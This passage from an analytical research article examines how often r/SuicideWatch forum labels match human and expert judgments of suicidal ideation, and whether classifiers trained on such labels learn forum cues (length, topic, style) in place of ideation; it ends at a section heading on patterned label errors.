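By the crowd's standard, about 176,000 of the r/SuicideWatch posts are suicidal, as are the 23,000 from other forums. The forum rule therefore misses about 12% of the 199,000 posts that readers would call suicidal. In the balanced sample, it missed only 13 of 411, or 3%. Both calculations use the same error rate for comparison posts, but the share missed is higher in the full dataset because it has four times as many comparison posts as suicidal ones.

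*Robin* reports 89% accuracy and an F1 of 0.87 for agreement between the forum labels and the crowd. With the same correction applied for the full dataset, accuracy would rise to about 94%, because most posts belong to the class with fewer errors, and F1 would fall to about 0.84. Both scores are valid, but a reader needs the estimated counts to know how many suicidal posts the dataset mislabels.

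The estimate of 23,000 missed posts is based on only 13 posts in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 14,000 to 39,000, or roughly 7% to 18% of all the suicidal posts. The estimate of 45,000 wrong positives is more precise, with a range of about 38,000 to 53,000. Both ranges assume that the crowd's majority was right, and Robin's builders believe that some of the rejected posts could be suicidal in context.

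Robin's builders included posts from r/SuicideBereavement so that programs would learn to separate grief from ideation. But more than half of the comparison posts came from r/CasualConversation, r/self and r/relationships. r/SuicideBereavement supplied only 3,305, and a random sample of 500 would contain about two of them. The 2.6% error rate is therefore weak evidence about the bereavement posts, for which the label "non-suicidal" is probably least reliable. The builders could have checked those labels with a separate sample from that forum.

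### Ideation and risk

The UMD set seems to offer a more authoritative check, because four experts rated every user. They placed 36 of 245 users at no risk, 50 at low risk, 115 at moderate risk and 44 at severe risk. The experts therefore confirmed 85% of the forum labels if any risk counts, or 65% if only moderate or severe risk counts.

Neither percentage measures ideation. An expert could give a "low" rating to someone with a passing wish to be dead, or to someone with no present suicidal thoughts because they are isolated or have attempted suicide before. The ideation label is therefore probably right for some of the 50 low-risk users and wrong for others, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

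The experts' ratings also show how much the result depends on the threshold readers use. For the same 245 users, Shing and colleagues derived one consensus from the two experts given long instructions and another from the two given short ones.

| | Long instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 38 | 42 |
| Low risk | 58 | 17 |
| Moderate risk | 71 | 108 |
| Severe risk | 78 | 78 |

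The two pairs found nearly the same number of users at no risk, but the pair with long instructions chose "low" more than three times as often. If only moderate and severe risk count as confirmation, the long-instruction pair confirmed 61% of the labels and the short-instruction pair 76%. Both pairs read the same posts by the same users, so this difference came from the instructions or the individual experts. The pairs differed much less on the proportion of users at any risk, which was 84% and 83%.

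Crowd workers rated the 621 users in the CLPsych 2019 competition and placed 159 (26%) at no risk and 63 at low risk. Experts placed 15% of the users they rated at no risk. Part of this gap may come from differences between the samples. Among the 245 users whom both groups rated, the crowd placed 47 at no risk and the experts placed 36.

The competition's organisers used both cut-offs. Their "flagged" score separated users at no risk from everyone else, because moderators shouldn't waste time on people who need no attention. Their "urgent" score separated users at moderate or severe risk from the rest. Each cut-off suits a practical purpose, but if researchers use them to check the forum label, the human ratings agree with it for 74% of these users under the first and 64% under the second.

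### How a category can change sides

In the C-SSRS Reddit set, the agreement rate depends on how people who mention risk factors without expressing a wish to harm themselves are classified. The labels Gaur and others produced in 2019 place 207 of the 500 users in the Supportive and Indicator categories, and the other 293 (59%) in the categories for ideation, suicidal behaviour and attempt.

The counts differ in the 2021 follow-up, *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality*. It reports removing 52 Indicator users and lists 122 Supportive ones, a total of 174, which leaves about 65% of users in the other three categories. The psychiatrists may have revised some labels when they went back to rate individual posts, but the only reason the follow-up gives for removing the Indicator users is that the psychiatrists disagreed about them. The two percentages are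 best treated as results from different versions of the data.

*Menta* (2025), a paper about a small language model that predicts mental health conditions on a phone, groups the dataset's categories differently. It counts Indicator, along with ideation, behaviour and attempts, as a sign of suicide risk, and treats only Supportive users as negative. With the 2019 counts, this grouping would raise the confirmed share from 59% to 78% without any change in the psychiatrists' ratings. It is defensible for a program meant to detect risk factors, but not for a test of ideation.

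The low confirmation rate is rather surprising given how Gaur's group selected users. They started with 92,700 users and applied a computational method for identifying potentially suicidal people, which should have favoured users with ideation. But the 500 users in the final set had written an average of 31.5 posts each, and people who write that much may include many regular helpers. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* reports that a later dataset dropped the Supportive category because its data didn't include users' comments. This suggests that Gaur's psychiatrists classed some people as Supportive because of their replies to others. A dataset made only from opening posts would leave out many of those replies, so the 59% probably understates how often the labels in such a dataset are right.

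### One post or several

A reader who sees more of someone's writing has more chances to find suicidal ideation. Li and Zhao (2025) measured this effect in *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, using 500 sequences of three consecutive r/SuicideWatch posts by the same user. Two annotators rated the first post, then the first two together, then all three. They also read other people's comments on the first two posts.

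| What the annotators had read | Indicator | Ideation | Behavior | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 28% | 42.8% | 22% | 7.2% |
| First two posts | 12% | 42% | 32.6% | 13.4% |
| All three posts | 6.8% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 17.6% |

In this study, Indicator means that the person expresses no explicit suicidal thoughts or has resolved them. If the other categories count as confirmation, the annotators confirmed 72% of the forum labels after reading one post and 93% after reading three.

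Li and Zhao interpret the change as a possible escalation of risk over time, and conclude that ratings based on one post may systematically underestimate risk. The second conclusion is plausible, because a person may mention an attempt in one post and leave it out of the next. The evidence for escalation is weaker, because their rules count any past attempt as Attempt and any past self-harm as at least Behavior, however long ago it happened. Adding earlier posts raised the rating of the third post in 171 cases and never lowered it. Ratings made this way would rise even if people's suicidal thoughts came and went without getting worse.

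If every post had an independent 28% chance of being an Indicator post, 8% of users would have two in a row and 2% would have three. The actual figures were higher, at 12% and 6.8%, presumably because posts by the same person tend to be similar. A small group of users kept writing in r/SuicideWatch without expressing current suicidal thoughts.

In the UMD set, too, users whom the experts placed at no risk had written fewer posts in the forum than those at severe risk, with averages of 1.08 and 2.05. The experts were told to keep each user's highest rating, so an extra post could raise a person's level but not reduce it. People at greater risk may also post more often, and the averages can't show how much each explanation contributes.

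A user-level confirmation rate overstates the accuracy of a dataset that labels single posts. If someone expresses suicidal thoughts on Monday and thanks the forum on Friday, a positive label is correct for the user but may be wrong for Friday's post. Conversely, researchers who use a post-level audit to judge a user-level dataset would count the thank-you message as an error, even though the person had disclosed suicidal thoughts four days earlier.

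### How the samples were drawn

Zheng and colleagues rated by far the most posts and put 4,615 of 14,613 (31.6%) in the Indicator category, which covers concern about others and posts whose writers deny any suicidal intent. The other 68.4%, labelled Ideation, Behavior or Attempt, can't all count as current ideation, because annotators chose Attempt whenever a post mentioned an earlier attempt, whether or not the writer still had suicidal thoughts, and Behavior included self-harm without a clear intention to die. Ideation alone accounts for 48.8% of the posts, so these three categories would put the share with current ideation between 48.8% and 68.4%. The share could be even higher if annotators used Indicator for people who wished to be dead but denied any intention to act.

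The sample also favoured frequent posters. Its 1,265 users averaged 11.6 posts each, compared with 1.8 per user in the archive Zheng's team sampled. Frequent posters may write more updates, thanks and advice than someone who visits the forum once in a crisis, which would increase the Indicator share. But the team had already removed posts unrelated to suicide risk, which would have reduced that share. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without the removed posts.

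Training and supervision were stricter than in most of these projects. Annotators had to reach 95% accuracy on 100 practice posts, and supervisors checked a tenth of each day's work. But only 30% of the posts had more than one annotator. A second person looked at the rest only if the annotator reported a post as doubtful or a supervisor happened to check it. The training and checks make the labels more consistent with the project's definitions, but anyone who defines ideation differently would still need to re-sort the Attempt and Behavior posts.

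The 28.2% Indicator share in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* is not independent support for Zheng's figure, because both depend at least partly on r/SuicideWatch posts from 2020 and 2021. The researchers took 2,100 of their 2,999 posts from a collection made at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media* (2024) traces the labelled part of that collection to an archive of 139,455 posts by 76,186 users from those two years. Zheng's team used the same archive, and so did Li and Zhao, who found 28% in the Indicator category after one post.

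The sources also disagree about where the posts in the Hong Kong collection came from. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* says they came from 14 forums, including r/depression and r/anxiety, while Zheng's team and Li and Zhao say they came from r/SuicideWatch alone. If the 14-forum description is right, some of the 28.2% were never in r/SuicideWatch, and the figure can't measure that forum's error rate. The researchers collected another 899 posts from r/SuicideWatch themselves, but kept only those on which the original poster had also commented, which excluded anyone who posted and didn't return.

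Their readers agreed with each other less than those in the other post-level projects, with a kappa of 0.56. The definitions may have contributed, because an Indicator post was supposed to contain no explicit expression concerning suicide, but the paper's example of one discusses why people die by suicide. An annotator who followed the definition could therefore label a worried friend's post differently from one who followed the example.

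In 2026, Krishnan and colleagues' psychiatrist rated 127 of 516 posts (24.6%) as Indicator, but this doesn't show that 75% of the forum labels were right. The collectors favoured the less common levels, so Krishnan and colleagues state that their distribution doesn't estimate how common each level is on the platform. Different collection targets for each level would have produced a different percentage from the same forum.

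In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (May 2025), Patil, Tao and Gedhu came closer to asking about ideation in clinical terms. They used ratings that psychologists and trained assessors had given to about 1,200 r/SuicideWatch posts. A score of 0 meant that a post was unrelated to suicidal ideation, and 1 meant a wish to be dead, so passive wishes had their own score. The readers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82. The paper shows the distribution of scores only as a chart and gives no count of posts scored 0.

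Patil and colleagues kept posts of fewer than 128 words and excluded anyone who had posted more than once during the collection period. Their sample therefore favours brief, single disclosures, while Zheng's favours people who returned many times. A difference between the two studies' results would be hard to attribute to the readers, even if both teams had used the same definitions.

### Why the figures shouldn't be averaged

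The unweighted average of the table's eight rows is 77% with the broader cut-off for risk and the later version of the C-SSRS Reddit set. Using the stricter cut-off for the two risk datasets lowers it to 73% on the same posts. Weighting the rows by sample size wouldn't help, because Zheng's team rated more items than all the others combined, so the average would mostly reflect their categories and the frequent posters in their sample.

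The right figure depends on what a dataset labels and what its user wants the label to mean. For single posts and current ideation, the closest matches are the checks by the 2018 psychiatrists and Robin's crowd, although one used a special rule and the other did not define "suicidal". Their results suggest that human readers would judge between 14% and 20% of positive forum labels to be wrong. If the same rates applied to SDD, about 17,000 to 24,000 of its 116,037 "suicide" labels would be wrong.

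That estimate is rough, because Komati's description leaves out how the posts in SDD were selected from the forum. An estimate for SDD's "non-suicide" posts would be rougher still, because they all came from r/teenagers, one of 13 forums in Robin's mixture, and its builders published a single error rate for all 13 together.

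## What classifiers trained on forum labels learn

A classifier that reproduces forum labels almost perfectly has to flag many posts that readers don't consider suicidal. Crowd workers rejected 20.4% of the r/SuicideWatch posts they read for *Robin*. At that rate, readers would find no suicidal ideation in 204 of every 1,000 posts. A classifier that flags 97% of the forum's posts would miss only 30 of the 1,000. Even if all 30 were among the 204, it would still flag the other 174, or 85% of the posts readers rejected.

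In general, if a share *n* of the forum's posts express no ideation and the classifier misses a share *m* of all the forum's posts, then it flags at least this share of the posts without ideation:

(n − m) / n

If 14.3% of the posts labelled suicidal contain no ideation, the share that psychiatrists rejected in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums*, the classifier flags at least 79% of those posts. That minimum assumes that every labelled post the classifier missed was one without ideation. If its misses had nothing to do with ideation, it would flag 97% of the posts without it.

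The audits also limit how well a genuine detector of suicidal ideation could score against forum labels. In a balanced dataset whose comparison posts contain no ideation, a program that agreed with the crowd about every post would flag 79.6% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and nothing else. Its accuracy would be 90% and its F1 0.89. At the psychiatrists' rate, the figures would be 93% and 0.92. Classifiers trained on SDD have scored about 97%, so they do better on forum labels than a program that shared the readers' judgment could.

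SDD might contain fewer mislabelled posts than the samples people checked, since nobody knows how Komati selected its posts. But a perfect detector could reach an F1 of 97% only if readers would reject fewer than 6% of the posts labelled "suicide", less than half the psychiatrists' rate. Classifiers might also detect signs of ideation that readers miss. That could explain why they match the label on some ambiguous posts about the writer, but it is unlikely to explain why they match it on posts from people asking how to help a friend.

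### Cues that separate the forums

A classifier can use any difference between r/SuicideWatch and the comparison forums, even one unrelated to the writer's state of mind. The most obvious difference is topic. Worried friends, bereaved relatives and people with suicidal thoughts all write about suicide, while people in r/teenagers mostly write about other things.

Removing the word "suicide" from posts doesn't make them much harder to classify. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* removed every word with the stem "suicide", and its classifiers still reached an F1 of 92% on posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/ShowerThoughts. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) merged five public collections, including SDD's "suicide" posts, into four classes: anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation.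 The system they selected, which averages the predictions of three language models, had an F1 of 0.969 for the suicidal class. Masking common Reddit vocabulary and the names of conditions, including "suicidal" and "depressed", lowered it only to 0.965.

A much simpler program that counts words and pairs of words reached 0.945 on the same class. This is only weak evidence that vocabulary is nearly enough to classify the posts, because the suicidal class made up 85% of the test posts and labelling every post suicidal would have scored 0.92. The scores are therefore of little use for comparing methods, but they do show that a program can score high without explicit condition names.

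Length is another strong cue in SDD, where posts labelled "suicide" average 202 words and the others 61. Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025), in *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, give the standard deviations as 255 and 139 words. If lengths in each class were log-normally distributed, as text lengths often are, a random "suicide" post would be longer than a random "non-suicide" post about 84% of the time, so a program that only counted words would have an AUC of about 0.84. This is a rough estimate, and anyone with the file could calculate the exact figure in a few minutes.

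Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied a length gap of almost the same size in Urdu fake news detection. In one collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A classifier trained on it labelled 99.7% of the articles in a second collection as fake, although only half of them were. Both kinds of article in the second collection averaged 160 to 170 words, so a program that had learned to treat long articles as fake would give this result. (Haroon also reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the test, but near-constant answers on balanced data should give about 0.33, so the counts are safer to use.)

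However, when Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and trained a new classifier, F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. Other cues evidently made up for most of the lost length information. Haroon didn't test the new classifier on the second collection, which would have shown more directly whether length caused the failure. Truncating the posts in SDD might also barely change the score, but that wouldn't prove that classifiers trained on the full posts ignore length.

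The two forums in SDD also differ in users' ages and in the writing style people adopt in each forum. r/teenagers is for adolescents, while r/SuicideWatch is not meant for a particular age group. A classifier could learn to treat references to rent, a marriage or a former employer as signs of suicidal ideation, and school slang as a sign of its absence. It would then be most likely to miss suicidal teenagers who write like other teenagers.

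The posts also differ in mood. Dzafic and colleagues ran two emotion classifiers on SDD and found mainly sadness, anger and fear in the "suicide" posts, and neutral emotion and anger in the others. On SWMH, which contains several forums about distress, the same classifiers found sadness in both r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. A model that responded mainly to sadness could therefore do well on SDD but confuse the two forums in SWMH.

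Finally, forum users have conventions, such as mentioning that they are using a throwaway account, adding a note when they edit a post, or addressing the moderators. Boulila and colleagues masked a list of such terms, at least one of which appeared in 17.7% of their test posts. The F1 for the suicidal class fell only from 0.969 to 0.968, so their system didn't depend on the listed words. But most of the other classes also came from Reddit, where people use the same words, so these terms would have done little to separate the classes. The researchers also point out that masking a list of words can't remove differences in style.

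Boulila and colleagues ruled out duplicate posts as the explanation for the high score. If copies of the same post appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by memorising them. After the team rebuilt the split to prevent this, only 83 of 22,380 test posts closely resembled a training post, and excluding them made no real difference to the score. The team couldn't check whether the same authors appeared in both sets, because the merged file contained no author names.

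### Two public classifiers on three datasets

Dzafic and colleagues mainly wanted to build a Turkish dataset of suicidal ideation, labelled by two researchers and an expert, with language models used to settle some of the less sensitive disagreements. They also wanted to know whether they could trust the English datasets and classifiers others used. They downloaded two suicide classifiers from Hugging Face and ran them, without further training, on SDD, SWMH and the C-SSRS Reddit set. The classifiers were SENTINET, which was obscure, and a model based on the language model RoBERTa, which had about 30,500 downloads.

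For SWMH, posts from r/SuicideWatch counted as suicidal and all others as non-suicidal. For the C-SSRS set, the labels Ideation, Behavior and Attempt counted as suicidal, and Supportive and Indicator as non-suicidal. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Dataset | Source of labels | SENTINET F1 | SENTINET AUC | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | Forum | 96.6 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
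| SWMH | Forum | 45.3 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 81.0 |
| C-SSRS Reddit set | Psychiatrists | 54.7 | 57.3 | 16.3 | 55.8 |

Both classifiers ranked posts only slightly better than chance when tested against the psychiatrists' labels. Dzafic and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns, such as forum identifiers or a community's phrasing, instead of signs of suicidal ideation. They call this "source attribution" and want researchers who train on automatic labels to stop claiming to detect suicidal ideation. They still consider automatically labelled datasets useful for giving a language model general exposure to social media before training it on better labels.

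Several features of the test make this contrast hard to interpret. The SDD scores may be too high because the models' training data overlapped with SDD. SENTINET had trained on 8,532 posts that also appear in SDD. For RoBERTa, the researchers found only 216 matching posts, but their table lists SDD as its training data. If RoBERTa's developer had edited the posts before training, a search for identical text would have missed most of the copies, and the model's score of 96.9 would partly reflect memorisation.

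RoBERTa's F1 of 16.3 on the C-SSRS set may be the F1 for the suicidal class alone. The paper describes its scores as macro F1, but calling every post non-suicidal would give a macro F1 of about 30 on this data. If 16.3 is the suicidal-class F1, the classifier found roughly 9% of the posts labelled suicidal. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a post, so the AUC of 55.8 is better evidence that the classifier's scores had little to do with the labels.

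### What copied labels do to a score

The labels are a more serious problem. In 2019 the psychiatrists gave each of the 500 users one label. Dzafic and colleagues appear to have applied that label to every post the user wrote, since they list 9,127 posts under the five labels but exactly 500 users. If so, an everyday remark by someone who expressed suicidal thoughts in another post would count as suicidal, and a program that correctly didn't flag it would be marked wrong.

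A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a perfect program flags every post that expresses suicidal ideation and no others. If *a* is the share of such posts among those by users labelled suicidal, and *b* the share among those by other users, then its AUC is

AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

If 30% of the first group's posts and 10% of the second group's express ideation (invented figures), a program that detects ideation perfectly gets an AUC of 0.60. The same program would get SENTINET's 57.3% if the groups differed by about 15 percentage points. Whether or not SENTINET is perfect, the test could hardly have identified a good classifier.

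SENTINET's poor score may be evidence that the C-SSRS labels don't follow from the text. Its developers had trained it on the full C-SSRS set, so it failed to reproduce labels it had been trained on. Dzafic and colleagues consider the score more damning because this training should have given SENTINET an unfair advantage. Its developers may also have grouped the five categories differently, for example by counting Indicator as suicidal.

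In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning*, Long, Cabral and colleagues (2022) gave each post in the UMD set its author's risk rating. Their classifiers also scored low, even though they had been trained on that same dataset. Most of the neural networks predicted the four risk levels with an accuracy of 45% to 60%, and since 58% of the posts belonged to "severe" users, always answering "severe" would have done about as well. The models did better on tweets that people had rated one by one. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to the labelling, although the two datasets also differ in platform and number of categories.

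The task is difficult even with better labels. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality*, a later paper from Gaur's group, reports models for the C-SSRS users with AUCs of 0.78 for ideation and supportive behaviour and 0.64 for suicidal behaviour and attempts. Those scores are for users, so they can't be compared directly with the results for SENTINET and RoBERTa, but they suggest that 99% is an unrealistic expectation on this dataset. Repeating Dzafic and colleagues' test with the psychiatrists' later ratings of individual posts would remove the test's main flaw.

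RoBERTa classified most posts in every category as non-suicidal, which doesn't fit a simple version of source attribution either. The C-SSRS users had all posted in r/SuicideWatch, so if their texts came mainly from that forum and RoBERTa had learned to recognise it, it should have flagged nearly everything. One possible explanation is that many of the texts are comments or come from other mental health forums. Another is length. Posts in the C-SSRS set average between 66 and 89 words, much closer to SDD's "non-suicide" posts than to its "suicide" posts, so a classifier that had learned SDD's length gap would tend to label them non-suicidal. But short posts also contain less evidence, so the researchers would have had to vary length separately to tell whether length itself affected the results.

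Results on SWMH offer some evidence in the classifiers' favour. Both programs had an AUC above 80%, which means they usually gave posts from r/SuicideWatch higher scores than posts from r/depression, r/Anxiety, r/offmychest and r/bipolar. Teenage slang and cheerfulness can't explain that ranking, since none of these forums is known for either. Length can't explain much of it, because r/SuicideWatch posts in SWMH average 182 words, within the range of 159 to 250 for the other forums. The programs must have learned something more specific than general distress, although it could be suicide as a topic.

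SENTINET's and RoBERTa's low F1 scores on SWMH come largely from posts in r/depression. SENTINET classified most of these posts as suicidal, and RoBERTa about half. Some of those flags were probably correct, because readers in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* found suicidal ideation in 24% of the r/depression posts they checked. Both programs flagged far more than 24%, so those correct flags can account for only part of the measured error.

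### Forum-label training against expert labels

*Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* comes closer to a fair test because it trained classifiers on forum labels and compared them with human judgments of single posts. The classifiers used word frequencies, dictionary categories for emotions and similar themes, and simple sentiment scores. Four experiments paired each of two kinds of training with each of two sets of test posts.

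| Experiment | Training labels | Test posts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | r/SuicideWatch and r/ShowerThoughts | 92% |
| 2 | Human | The same, plus r/depression and r/Anxiety | 81% |
| 3 | Forum | r/SuicideWatch and r/ShowerThoughts | 92% |
| 4 | Forum | The same, plus r/depression and r/Anxiety | 78% |

In experiments 3 and 4, the training set held 5,000 unread posts from r/SuicideWatch and 5,000 from r/ShowerThoughts. The test posts were those that people had read, 385 in experiment 3 and 785 in experiment 4. The researchers balanced the two classes for testing by adding suicidal examples, so a classifier that always answers "suicidal" would get an F1 of 66%.

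Training on forum labels lowered scores only slightly. On the easier posts, one type of classifier fell from 92% to 89% and another matched the earlier best score. On the harder posts, the best score fell only from 81% to 78%, even though the forum-trained classifiers had not been trained on any posts from r/depression or r/Anxiety, while those in experiment 2 had. The researchers concluded that it is valid to assume all r/SuicideWatch posts are suicidal when the comparison posts are clearly different.

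Their own counts show that experiment 3 couldn't establish this. A program that recognised the forum perfectly, without detecting suicidal ideation at all, would be wrong about only 25 posts, the ones from r/SuicideWatch that the psychiatrists had rejected. The table below compares the real results with what such programs would have scored with the classes balanced in the same way.

| Program | Experiment 3: F1 | Experiment 3: accuracy | Experiment 4: F1 | Experiment 4: accuracy |
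|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the readers about every post | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags exactly the posts from r/SuicideWatch | 95% | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| Flags every post from the three distress forums | 95% | 95% | 76% | 68% |
| Flags everything | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Forum-trained classifiers in the study | 89% to 92% | 89% (logistic regression) | 78% | 77% |

A program that perfectly identified each post's forum would have outperformed the real classifiers in both experiments, so neither result shows that they detected suicidal ideation. In Experiment 4, the real classifiers were 77% accurate, while a program that only separated distress from idle thoughts would have been 68% accurate. The classifiers must therefore have distinguished some r/SuicideWatch posts from other distressed posts, much as SENTINET and RoBERTa did on SWMH.

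The psychiatrists' special rule for strongly depressed posts in r/SuicideWatch also slightly favours classifiers that recognise the forum. The researchers did not report how often the classifiers flagged the 25 posts in r/SuicideWatch without ideation or the 55 posts in r/depression and r/Anxiety with it. Those figures could have settled whether the classifiers were detecting ideation or recognising the forum.

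### Moving to other data

Researchers often look for shortcuts by testing a classifier on a dataset that someone else collected. Boulila and colleagues did this with SDCNL, whose posts come from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression. They removed 83 posts that closely resembled their training data and tested on 916 of the rest. Macro F1 was 0.723, down from 0.969 for suicidal posts in their own data.

But SDCNL's labels are also forum labels, and they are particularly unreliable for ideation. If readers' judgments in SDCNL matched those in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums*, a perfect detector of suicidal ideation would have a macro F1 of only about 0.81 against these labels, assuming equal classes. With *Robin*'s rate for r/SuicideWatch, the figure would be 0.78. So the system's shortfall as a detector of ideation may be much smaller than the fall from 0.969 suggests. The test shows that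 r/SuicideWatch is hard to distinguish from r/depression, as expected given their overlap.

Other tests use a different kind of post. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a system trained on SDD and tested on 1,605 posts from outside that dataset, which a language model wrote to express suicidal ideation indirectly. This is a sensible way to check whether a classifier needs explicit statements. But every post in the test is positive, so a program that flagged everything would score perfectly, and the test can't show whether the system also flags people who are merely tired or sad.

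Researchers working on other conditions found problems with substitute labels before anyone ran these tests. In the most relevant study, on schizophrenia, Ernala and others (2019) found that their models did poorly on verified patients. Harrigian and others (2020) found that depression models often performed worse when moved from one social media dataset to another. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) cites the Ernala study as part of the evidence that models trained on substitute labels depend on surface wording and get worse on new data.

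Hassan also tested whether the features that help predict human labels differ from those that help predict automatic ones. The models detected stress in 12,906 posts from four datasets, two labelled by people and two by automatic rules. One model used 154 features of style, such as punctuation, negation and sentence rhythm. Adding short sequences of letters, which capture the wording, lowered macro F1 by 0.072 on the human labels and raised it by 0.020 on the automatic ones. The pattern also appeared when Hassan compared only the two Twitter datasets, so it wasn't just a difference between platforms.

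If suicide datasets behave the same way, classifiers trained on automatic labels would tend to rely on wording that human judgments don't support. Hassan didn't test any suicide datasets, and the evidence for stress is not conclusive. A more conservative check of the main difference gave a p-value of 0.092, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The automatic labelling on Twitter also counted every post as stressed if its user had reported a diagnosis, which is the same problem as the copied labels in the C-SSRS test.

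Larger drops can be even harder to interpret. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained models to recognise depression, anxiety and stress. AUC fell from about 0.98 on the original data to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter. These figures exclude a model that had already trained on the Reddit data. But the new datasets labelled emotions, which the researchers converted, counting an angry comment as stress and a fearful one as anxiety. The new texts were also far shorter, averaging 14 and 19 words instead of 118. A model could have learned valid signs of depression and still done badly, because the test changed the platform, the text length and the meaning of the labels together.

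### Topics inside a classifier

Researchers can examine how a classifier represents different kinds of post instead of comparing scores. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained ALBERT, a small language model, on the UMD set. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into 4,096 simpler features, only a few of which should be active for any piece of text.

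For each of several topics, they averaged the features over posts about that topic and measured the cosine distance between that average and the average for unrelated Reddit posts. Cosine distance is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. They repeated this for a second model, trained on part of the UMD set and on posts that ChatGPT had written to cover neglected topics.

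| Topic | Model trained on the UMD set | Model with added topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |

The model trained only on the UMD set barely separated posts about bullying or immigration from ordinary Reddit posts, but it separated posts about hopelessness and money problems more clearly. Ghanadian and colleagues attribute such gaps to the training data, in which some problems appear often and others rarely. A forum-labelled dataset likewise reflects how often each problem comes up in the forum. If few people in r/SuicideWatch write about immigration, a classifier has little chance to learn how someone in that situation might express suicidal thoughts.

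This is indirect evidence about forum labels, because the UMD model learned from human risk ratings. The topic posts in the test were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. The added training data also included synthetic posts, so part of the increase in the last column may reflect the model getting better at recognising ChatGPT's style. A large distance shows that the model represents a topic distinctly, but not that it uses the topic to decide who is suicidal. The researchers suggest testing this in future work by changing a feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

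### A decisive test

To tell whether a classifier detects ideation or the forum, researchers need posts for which the two disagree.

| Post | A detector of ideation | A detector of r/SuicideWatch |
|---|---|---|
| From r/SuicideWatch, with ideation | Flags it | Flags it |
| From r/SuicideWatch, without ideation | Doesn't flag it | Flags it |
| From another forum, with ideation | Flags it | Doesn't flag it |
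| From another forum, without ideation | Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it |

Most tests consist almost entirely of posts from the first and last rows, where both programs give the same answers. A better test would have several hundred posts in each row, labelled one at a time by readers who didn't know which forum each post came from. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* has only 25 posts without ideation, which is too few. If a classifier flagged 20 of them, the true rate of flagging such posts could plausibly be between 61% and 91%.

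Researchers could run half of this test now. Zheng and colleagues' 14,613 labelled posts all come from r/SuicideWatch, and 4,615 are labelled Indicator. A classifier that had learned only to recognise the forum would flag Indicator posts about as often as Ideation posts. SDD and Zheng's source archive both include posts from 2020, so anyone testing a classifier trained on SDD would first have to remove the posts that appear in both.

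Posts by worried friends often use the same words as posts by people at risk, so a further test is needed to separate ideation from suicide as a topic. Researchers could rewrite a post about a suicidal friend so that the writer is the one with suicidal thoughts, keeping the length, the tone and as much of the wording as possible. A classifier that detects the writer's own suicidal thoughts should give the two versions very different scores. Researchers could also retrain the classifier on posts matched for length and age group, and check whether it makes fewer errors on the two middle rows of the table.

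## Whether noisy forum labels can be corrected

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and have developed many methods for correcting them or limiting their effect on a classifier. How well these methods work depends on which labels are wrong. A classifier can still learn to label posts correctly when many errors are scattered across the dataset, but it will learn to repeat the errors if they are concentrated in one kind of post.

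### Scattered errors

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe noise with a short formula. Let η(x) be the probability that a text x expresses suicidal ideation. Let ρ1 be the chance that a post with ideation gets a negative label, and ρ0 the chance that a post without ideation gets a positive one. If these two rates are the same for every text, then

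P(positive forum label given x) = (1 − ρ1)η(x) + ρ0(1 − η(x)) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η(x)

If ρ0 + ρ1 < 1, this probability rises whenever η(x) rises. A program that perfectly ranks posts by how likely they are to have a positive forum label therefore perfectly ranks them by how likely they are to express ideation.

The crowd's judgments in *Robin* give some realistic rates. Workers read 1,000 posts and judged 411 of them suicidal. Of those 411, 13 had a negative forum label, so ρ1 is 3.2%. Of the 589 posts they judged non-suicidal, 102 had a positive label, so ρ0 is 17.3%. With these rates, the formula becomes 0.173 + 0.795η(x).

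| Chance that the post expresses ideation | Chance of a positive forum label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 41% | 50% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 89% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the threshold has moved. A classifier that flags every post with at least a 50% chance of a positive forum label would flag posts with only a 41% chance of ideation. A researcher who knew the two rates could correct this by solving the formula for η(x). If the errors in forum labels were random in this way, collecting more posts would also help, because the errors would average out.

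### Errors that follow a pattern

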